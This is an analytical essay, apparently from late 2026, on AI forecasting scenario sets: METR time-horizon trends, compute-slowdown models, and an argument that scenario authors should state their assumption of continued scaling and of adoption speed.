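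These results refute a stall in 2025, but AI could still stop improving in 2027. Hobbs and colleagues mention that possibility, although none of their four scenarios depicts it. They model a stall as one more doubling of the time horizon, with no growth after that. Applying this rule in December 2026 would give a ceiling of about 80 hours, higher than their slow scenario reaches in 2030. A government that wants to keep using the scenarios would therefore need to move the stall to a later date and raise the capability level at which it occurs.

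The comparison's reliability depends partly on METR's measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Dividing 12 hours by 2.3 leaves 5.2 hours, still above the stall ceiling. An error common to all the models would also change the 137 minutes from which the OECD started, so the comparison would change less than either figure. The November estimate is harder to compare because it uses new tasks, and METR mostly estimated how long people would need for them.

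The OECD's arithmetic also treats every doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the steps are unequal. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the historical trend covered this easier range, so the trend was a weaker guide to progress on longer tasks than a straight line on the graph suggests. Above 30 minutes, however, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling.

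A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. According to Faisal, the horizons for real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. The OECD paper defines its software figures by METR's measure, so by that measure its stall scenario has failed. But an official who reads "tasks that would take humans hours" as a description of work in a government office can't conclude from METR's chart alone that AI has passed that level.

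### The relative pace of different abilities

The OECD paper's four main scenarios vary the overall speed of progress but assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another. In the data the paper uses, the time horizon doubled every 2.5 months for science questions, every seven months for software and every 20 months for self-driving cars. The chapter that introduces the scenarios states this assumption, but the executive summary refers only to "variations".

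There are eight of these variations, two for each scenario. Forgetful AI is a version of Progress Continues in which memory and learning lag behind other abilities. In Digital-Only AI, systems do well at tasks on a computer but remain poor at physical work. Hobbs and colleagues score every variation from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, creativity, vision and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor and correct one's own reasoning.

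None of the variations combines rapid progress in software with poor judgement. In the closest, AI as a Narrow Tool, AI improves at coding and mathematics but can't direct its own work on longer projects. However, this is a variation of Progress Stalls, and metacognition rises from 2 to 4 in every version of Progress Continues.

The missing combination would be useful to plan for. METR's latest tests include tasks that call for judgement, and in one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough, although the best had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to borderline. Suppose a ministry expects AI to write its software and also to decide which programmes to cut. If coding ability keeps doubling while judgement improves slowly, the ministry will have excellent software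 but still need experienced officials to decide on the cuts.

### What a compute slowdown would do

The slower rates in the OECD paper are chosen to illustrate different futures, not calculated from a particular shortage. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker instead ask how the time horizon would change if companies could no longer increase their compute as quickly.

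In their model, the time horizon H depends on training compute C multiplied by A, a measure of how efficiently the algorithms use it. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which use compute E:

$$H = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-b}E^{\lambda}$$

The constant b makes progress harder as the algorithms get better, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The constant λ (lambda) sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^b. That rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so A must grow λ/b times as fast as E.

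Efficiency therefore depends on compute too. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, the growth rates obey

$$g_H = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{b}\right) g_K$$

where g_H is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_K is the growth rate of a company's total research compute, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute. From 2019 to 2025 both growth rates were roughly constant. Whitfill and his co-authors infer that everything between them in the equation was constant as well, and assume that it will stay so. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

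Applying this to the OECD's starting point would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to 14. Four doublings would then fit between October 2025 and June 2030, giving a time horizon of about 37 hours, close to the lower reading of Progress Slows. A planner could therefore describe that scenario as one in which compute grows half as fast as before, which is much easier to monitor than "progress slows".

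The researchers looked for evidence in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so differences between them should show the effect of compute alone. The researchers gave each combination of model family and test its own starting level, and a single slope then explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon across 30 data points. Correcting for models trained with an inefficient combination of size and data raised the figure to 95%. However, the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other tests. The researchers do not regard this evidence as decisive.

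One forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. This delay is longer because reliable performance comes later, so more of the progress towards it would take place after compute growth had slowed.

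The result depends heavily on the assumption that compute limits research and extra labour does little to speed it up. If AI systems could improve algorithms quickly without many more chips, a shortage of compute would cause a shorter delay or none. The study openly excludes this case, which has since become more relevant. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the seven months in the study. By the study's equation, research compute should have been growing about twice as fast, but Epoch AI's figures for training compute show no such change. Some other kind of research compute may have grown faster, or AI's help with research may have begun to matter in the way the model rules out. The size of the delay is therefore doubtful, but the study shows how much later AI might arrive if slower growth in compute still holds it back.

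### How a policy's ranking can change

A forecast that assumes continued scaling gives the probability of an outcome *if* scaling continues. A decision needs the overall probability, which also allows for scaling to stop. Let G mean that AI is good enough for some job by 2030, and let S mean that scaling continues until then. The overall probability is

$$P(G) = P(G \mid S)\,P(S) + P(G \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)$$

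The vertical bar means "given". The second term in the sum is the chance that AI becomes good enough even though scaling has stopped, perhaps through better methods.

An invented example shows why this matters. A city must decide how to check applications for building permits. It could sign a long contract for an AI service and dismiss most of its inspectors, or keep them and give them AI tools. Its accountants estimate the savings over ten years:

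| Plan | AI is good enough | AI is not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the contract | £100 million saved | £80 million lost |
| Keep the inspectors | £40 million saved | £10 million saved |

The city has a report that gives AI an 80% chance of being good enough. At that probability, the contract saves an average of £64 million and keeping the inspectors saves £34 million, so the city should sign.

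But the report's 80% assumed that scaling would continue. Suppose the city's advisers think there is a 60% chance of that, and only a 10% chance that AI would be good enough if scaling stopped. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 52%. The contract now saves £14 million on average and keeping the inspectors saves £26 million, so keeping them becomes the better choice even though nobody has disputed the report.

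The two plans are equally good when the overall probability is 60%, which corresponds to a 71% chance that scaling continues. An adviser who read the appliedAI Institute's 5% for a plateau as the entire chance of scaling stopping would put the chance that it continues at 95% and still sign. The advisers don't need to agree on an exact figure, only to know whether their own is above or below 71%. They would not have known to ask this if the report had left its premise unstated.

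### Warning signs

If the city could postpone the decision until it knew whether scaling had continued, it would sign in one case and keep its inspectors in the other. Its average savings would be 0.6 × £64 million plus 0.4 × £13 million, or about £44 million. That is £18 million more than the better of the two immediate choices, so waiting makes sense if the delay costs less than that.

To wait sensibly, the city needs signs that would show whether scaling was continuing. Once a scenario names the causes of a slowdown, its authors can say what each would look like:

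| Cause of the slowdown | What officials might see |
|---|---|
| Shortage of chips or electricity | Growth in chip sales falls, or new data centres wait longer for power. |
| Loss of investment | AI companies cancel data centres that they have already announced. |
| Larger models bring smaller gains | A model trained with much more compute scores little better than a smaller one built with the same methods. |
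| Reasoning training reaches its limits | The time horizon takes longer to double, although total compute is still growing. |
| Abilities do not carry over to work | Time horizons on METR's tasks rise, but success on tasks from real employees does not. |

Hobbs and colleagues reported that the compute used to train models to reason was growing tenfold a year, while total training compute was growing fourfold. Reasoning could take a larger share for a while, but by 2026 it would be using close to all the compute available, and its growth would then have to slow to the rate of the total. A lengthening doubling time from 2026 onwards would therefore have been one of these signs, supporting the slower scenarios, but by November METR's estimate showed no such change.

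Officials should react to the trend across many models rather than to a single model, because the trend is much more dependable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is more than two years of progress, so a stall could go unnoticed for some time. A city could decide in advance to review its plans if the longest time horizon across models rises by less than 50% in a year. Under the old trend it would more than triple, so such a small rise would be hard to explain as noise.

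Writing down a number also makes it easier to notice when a forecast was too cautious. A forecaster who had written only "AI will continue to improve" could not have made that correction. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. By early March she had publicly called her forecasts for software much too conservative. November's estimate of about a working week is at the top of her range.

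### Google DeepMind and the International AI Safety Report

An author can also state the premise without varying it. Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* plans safety research for one broad course of AI development and lists its assumptions in the main text. One is that developers will keep building the most advanced AI as they do now, by scaling up compute and data. DeepMind supports this assumption with a series of separate claims, so a reader who doubts only that these inputs can keep growing can see which claim to challenge.

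DeepMind further assumes that abilities will not jump suddenly when compute and research effort rise gradually. This matters for its advice because, if abilities grow fairly smoothly with these inputs, researchers can test safety methods on today's models and adjust them as new models arrive. Tests on earlier models would be much less useful if abilities jumped without a matching increase in inputs. Even under this assumption, progress could be very fast in calendar time if AI greatly increased the amount of research.

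The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, uses the OECD's scenarios to discuss AI in 2030. It therefore presents a plateau as a possible outcome alongside continued and accelerating progress. The OECD's page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* describes the scenario paper as a contribution to the report's safety assessment.

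The two documents are not independent, though. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Bengio as one of their nine experts and thank the safety report's writing team for its input.

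## Whether leaving the premise unstated is a fault

Google DeepMind told its readers in the main text that its safety plan assumes continued scaling. Other authors who rely on this premise could state it in a sentence or two, so leaving it out looks like a fault. The argument for that view has four steps:

1. If every scenario in a set assumes an uncertain premise, officials cannot use the set to find out how a plan would fare if the premise failed.
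2. Continued scaling was uncertain when the authors wrote their sets.
3. Readers cannot correct for a premise they cannot see.
4. Leaving the premise unstated is therefore a fault.

A fault here is a defect that makes a scenario set less useful, whether or not the author meant to hide anything. Using the same scaling assumption in every scenario is not in itself a fault. The UK health department did this in all three of its scenarios, but the published account mentions it, so readers can allow for it.

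### Sets written to prepare for dangerous AI

Some authors assume advanced AI on purpose, because they want governments to be ready for it. A fire drill assumes a fire in the same way, and that isn't a flaw in the drill. CIGI, the Canadian think tank, put superintelligence in three of its five scenarios for a similar reason.

The comparison to a fire drill works for questions about readiness. A drill shows whether staff can get out of the building, but not how much the company should spend on fire insurance, which also depends on how likely a fire is. Ministers can use a scenario about runaway AI to find out who would take charge in an emergency, but to decide what to give up now for protection, they also need to know how likely the scenario is.

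Precautions can do harm if the danger never arrives. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), argues that drastic policies designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be more like electricity or the internet. Suppose a government lets only two licensed companies build advanced models. Officials may find two companies easier to supervise than twenty if superintelligence is near, but if AI levels off, the government has protected those two from competition for no benefit. An emergency contact list takes almost no effort in either case, so nobody needs to check whether it would still make sense if AI levelled off.

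The objection therefore holds for cheap precautions. Authors who recommend expensive ones need to either include a scenario in which AI falls short of expectations or state clearly that their advice assumes it won't, even if they have a good reason to hold scaling fixed.

### The record to December 2026

So far, authors who took progress for granted have been right. The model behind the original ChatGPT could complete software tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By February 2026 the figure had risen to 12 hours, and METR's latest estimate is about a working week.

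Revenue has also kept growing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. The 2026 rate is based on only a few months, but revenue on this scale helps to pay for more compute.

In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study yet of how fast a single AI company is progressing. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's comparison that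 Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the two years to October 2025.

The size of the speed-up is less certain than its direction. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

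Mathematics has changed even more visibly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released work on 372 open problems, chosen from about 4,000 it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

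On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, and the proof is part of 17 million lines of Lean code. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Golden (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who did not yet understand the proof but called the computer "way pickier than I am". By early December, djbinder (2026) had reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months.

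This is overwhelming evidence that AI has gained new abilities, and weaker evidence that those abilities carry over to other work. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects the ideas to find uses once people understand them. AI is also doing less well at research that has no automatic check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in a test of open-ended research.

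### Being right, and being right for the reason given

This record does not show that continued scaling was never really uncertain. Whether authors were justified in assuming it depends on what they knew when they wrote, not on whether scaling then continued. If the ferry company builds its terminal without checking any birth records and the island's population then grows, the directors were lucky, but their assumption was still unjustified.

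Scenario writers in 2023 had good evidence about the next generation of models and much less about 2030. The sets that end in 2030 have four years left to run, so the premise of continued scaling has so far proved true for only part of their period. Some of the experts whom the UK government and the OECD consulted took the possibility of a halt seriously.

Continued scaling could also be likely without being certain. An author in 2023 might have given it a 90% chance and been right to make it the main case. A shipping firm expects its cargo to arrive but insures it anyway, because one loss could ruin the firm. If a halt in AI progress would make a plan fail as badly, a 10% chance of a halt is enough to justify testing the plan against it.

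Later evidence also raises doubts about the reason authors gave for expecting AI to keep improving. In 2023, GO-Science called better AI almost certain, citing scaling laws and larger training runs. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

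Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that share. METR ruled out the compute used to train models, but researchers also use compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers suddenly test more ideas has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

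L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it, and C is research compute. If AI doubles the labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its compute, progress becomes twice as fast. The added labour alone would account for 46% of that gain, and the rest would depend on the extra compute.

Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is less than half. The argument relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to buy, which is weaker evidence than a record of its purchases. How to divide the credit is also partly a matter of convention, since Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the chips without AI's help. If Tadepalli is right, though, a chip shortage would slow Anthropic's research much more than one would expect from METR's 80%, and officials should watch the supply of research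 compute as well as the size of training runs.

An author who expected progress from ever-larger training runs was therefore right that progress would continue, but at least partly wrong about its cause. Such an author could not have foreseen a doubling of the pace, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be right again in 2028.

### What readers can supply for themselves

The listeners in Aristotle's example knew that Olympic winners received crowns, so a speaker did not need to say so. Specialists in AI forecasting likewise know that a scenario for 2030 probably assumes further progress. Authors could leave that assumption unstated if specialists were the only readers.

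But most readers of a government scenario set work on hospitals, schools or taxes rather than on AI. Even a specialist cannot tell which of the six claims about scaling a scenario depends on, or until what year, if the scenario leaves this unstated. A scenario that depends on more chips until 2028 looks the same as one that depends only on better methods if neither gives a cause for AI progress.

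Experts may also be the people least likely to notice the premise. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that contradictory views of AI can each seem obvious to the people who hold them. An author who finds rapid progress obvious will leave the premise unstated, and a reader who finds slow change obvious will assume the opposite, without either realising that they disagree.

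Opinion about scaling also changes easily. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed people, and thought it strange that one product could change so many minds about the future of AI. An author in 2025 therefore could not count on readers to share any particular view of scaling, though such shifts in opinion do not prove that the evidence was evenly balanced.

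Authors cannot list every assumption, and need to state only those that informed people dispute and that would change the advice if false. The summary of the UK's second scenario set needed one more sentence: "All five scenarios assume rapid progress until 2028, so they do not test plans against an earlier slowdown."

The argument therefore holds for most published scenario sets, but not all. A note from one team of forecasters to another can leave scaling unstated without harm, and so can a scenario about copyright that would work with today's models. The omission is harmful in a national set that officials use for long contracts, because they may commit money without knowing that the scenarios assume continued scaling.

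### An assumption of slow progress

Authors can also take slow progress for granted. The OECD is unusually open about the chance of a stall, but its scenarios are a partial example, because all those with continuing growth start from the same seven-month doubling time.

AI was already moving faster. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months among models released in 2024 and 2025, and finds that a broader index of AI abilities also sped up about twofold in early 2024. Starting the OECD's two faster scenarios from 3.5 months makes a large difference to the results for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra:

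| Scenario | Starting from seven months | Starting from 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Continues | 8.3 hours | 30 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 8.8 hours | 48 hours |

METR's estimate of about 40 hours for recent models is between the two figures in the last column, though it is based on a new set of tasks. On the OECD's fastest path, AI would have reached 40 hours around September 2027, about a year later than it did. A ministry that used this path as its worst case for cyberattacks would have planned to finish its defences a year too late.

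The seven-month figure is in the paper, so the OECD did not hide it. But the name "Progress Accelerates" doesn't show that the scenario starts with slower progress than AI was already making. A reader would reasonably take the four scenarios to cover the plausible range, from a halt to very rapid progress.

*METR Time Horizons* handles slow progress better. Its chart has one line for the seven-month doubling trend, one for the 3.5-month trend, and one for a slowdown that returns to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. Because the slowdown has its own line and date, a reader in November could see that it was not happening.

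### When adoption matters more than capability

Narayanan and Kapoor think this debate puts too much weight on how fast AI improves. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and people deciding to use them. Each step takes time, and AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, at the end of this chain. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

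Their 2025 essay describes a world with far more advanced AI, and in November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expected capabilities to keep rising quickly. But they doubt that society will change as fast. Even if AI designs new drugs in a day, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a safe way to shorten them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence that a scenario can be right about the technology and wrong about its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a scenario for the years to 2026. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded the second point. This is only one scenario, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a theory to defend, but it shows that correct assumptions about scaling were not enough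 to predict the effects on society.

If they are right, the premise that most needs stating is how quickly people and organisations will adopt AI. GO-Science admitted that it had generally assumed more capable AI would lead to more adoption. For a ministry that wants to know how many accountants will need retraining, this could matter more than any assumption about chips. AI might advance exactly as the scenario describes while accountancy firms take 15 years to change how they work.

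theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that the dispute is really about capability after all. In this view, the two sides disagree only about whether AI will go on gaining abilities until it can do everything people can, including managing other AI systems. Such systems could remove many of the delays, since a firm would need fewer people to reorganise its work. But they could not make a regulator approve a drug without a trial, so theahura's reply is more convincing for office work than for medicine.

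Some effects also require very little adoption. A criminal needs only one copy of a capable model to attack a hospital's computers, even if the hospital uses no AI. AI companies can use a new model for their own research without waiting for customers, and METR's study suggests that this already matters at Anthropic.

Narayanan (2026) allows for this exception in the conference lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds until some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon. Authors should therefore choose which premise to put first based on their subject. The speed of adoption is the most important premise to state in scenarios about jobs or public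 services, and the speed of progress is the most important in those about cyberattacks or automated research.

### Scaling as a choice

Scenario planners usually reserve the background for things that nobody can change within the period. Everyone who will turn 65 in 2030 is already alive, so a pension ministry can safely put ageing in every scenario. Growth in compute is different, because companies have not yet ordered many of the chips they would use in 2030, and governments could block those orders. A set that treats both as background drivers may lead officials to think they can only adapt to AI's growth.

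The ferry company could make the same mistake. People move to the island partly because the boats are frequent, so if the directors treat population growth as a given, they will overlook the effect of their own timetable.

In 2026 the choice became a subject of public debate. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, traces September's alarm to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He especially worried that AI's growing ability to build its successors could outpace people's ability to control it. Aaronson wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press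 the companies on the pace of progress. Tadepalli's analysis favours slowing it by restricting research compute.

President Trump argued for speed at the United Nations later that month, saying that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. If he is right, a country that slows down alone lets a rival win. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, but they criticise those who treat slower capability growth as the main way to keep society safe. They want governments to do much more to make institutions resilient. They also warn that trying to preserve the status quo can block real benefits, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Sinha distrusts both the alarm and the hype, and argues that talk of superintelligent machines misdirects public concern.

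The arguments for slowing down and for racing ahead both rely on continued progress. If AI were about to level off on its own, Amodei would have little to slow, and other countries would soon catch up with the winner Trump describes. Both sides also assume that people's decisions affect the pace. A scenario set obscures the role of those decisions if it presents scaling as a trend that simply continues.

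How much control people have over the pace of AI research depends on who they are. A British hospital has to take the pace as given, and the health department was right to ask how to respond. The American government has far more influence, since it can restrict chips or negotiate with China. A single company is somewhere in between, since it might lose customers and staff to competitors if it slowed down alone. METR found that Anthropic had sped up even as its chief executive called for a slowdown, but much of that speed-up came before his essay, so it does not show that he ignored his own advice.

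A scenario set written for governments with this kind of influence should therefore include a slowdown that they choose as well as a technical stall. The two would need different plans. No developer would know how to make much better AI after a technical stall, but several would after an agreed slowdown, so officials would have to plan for one of them breaking the agreement.
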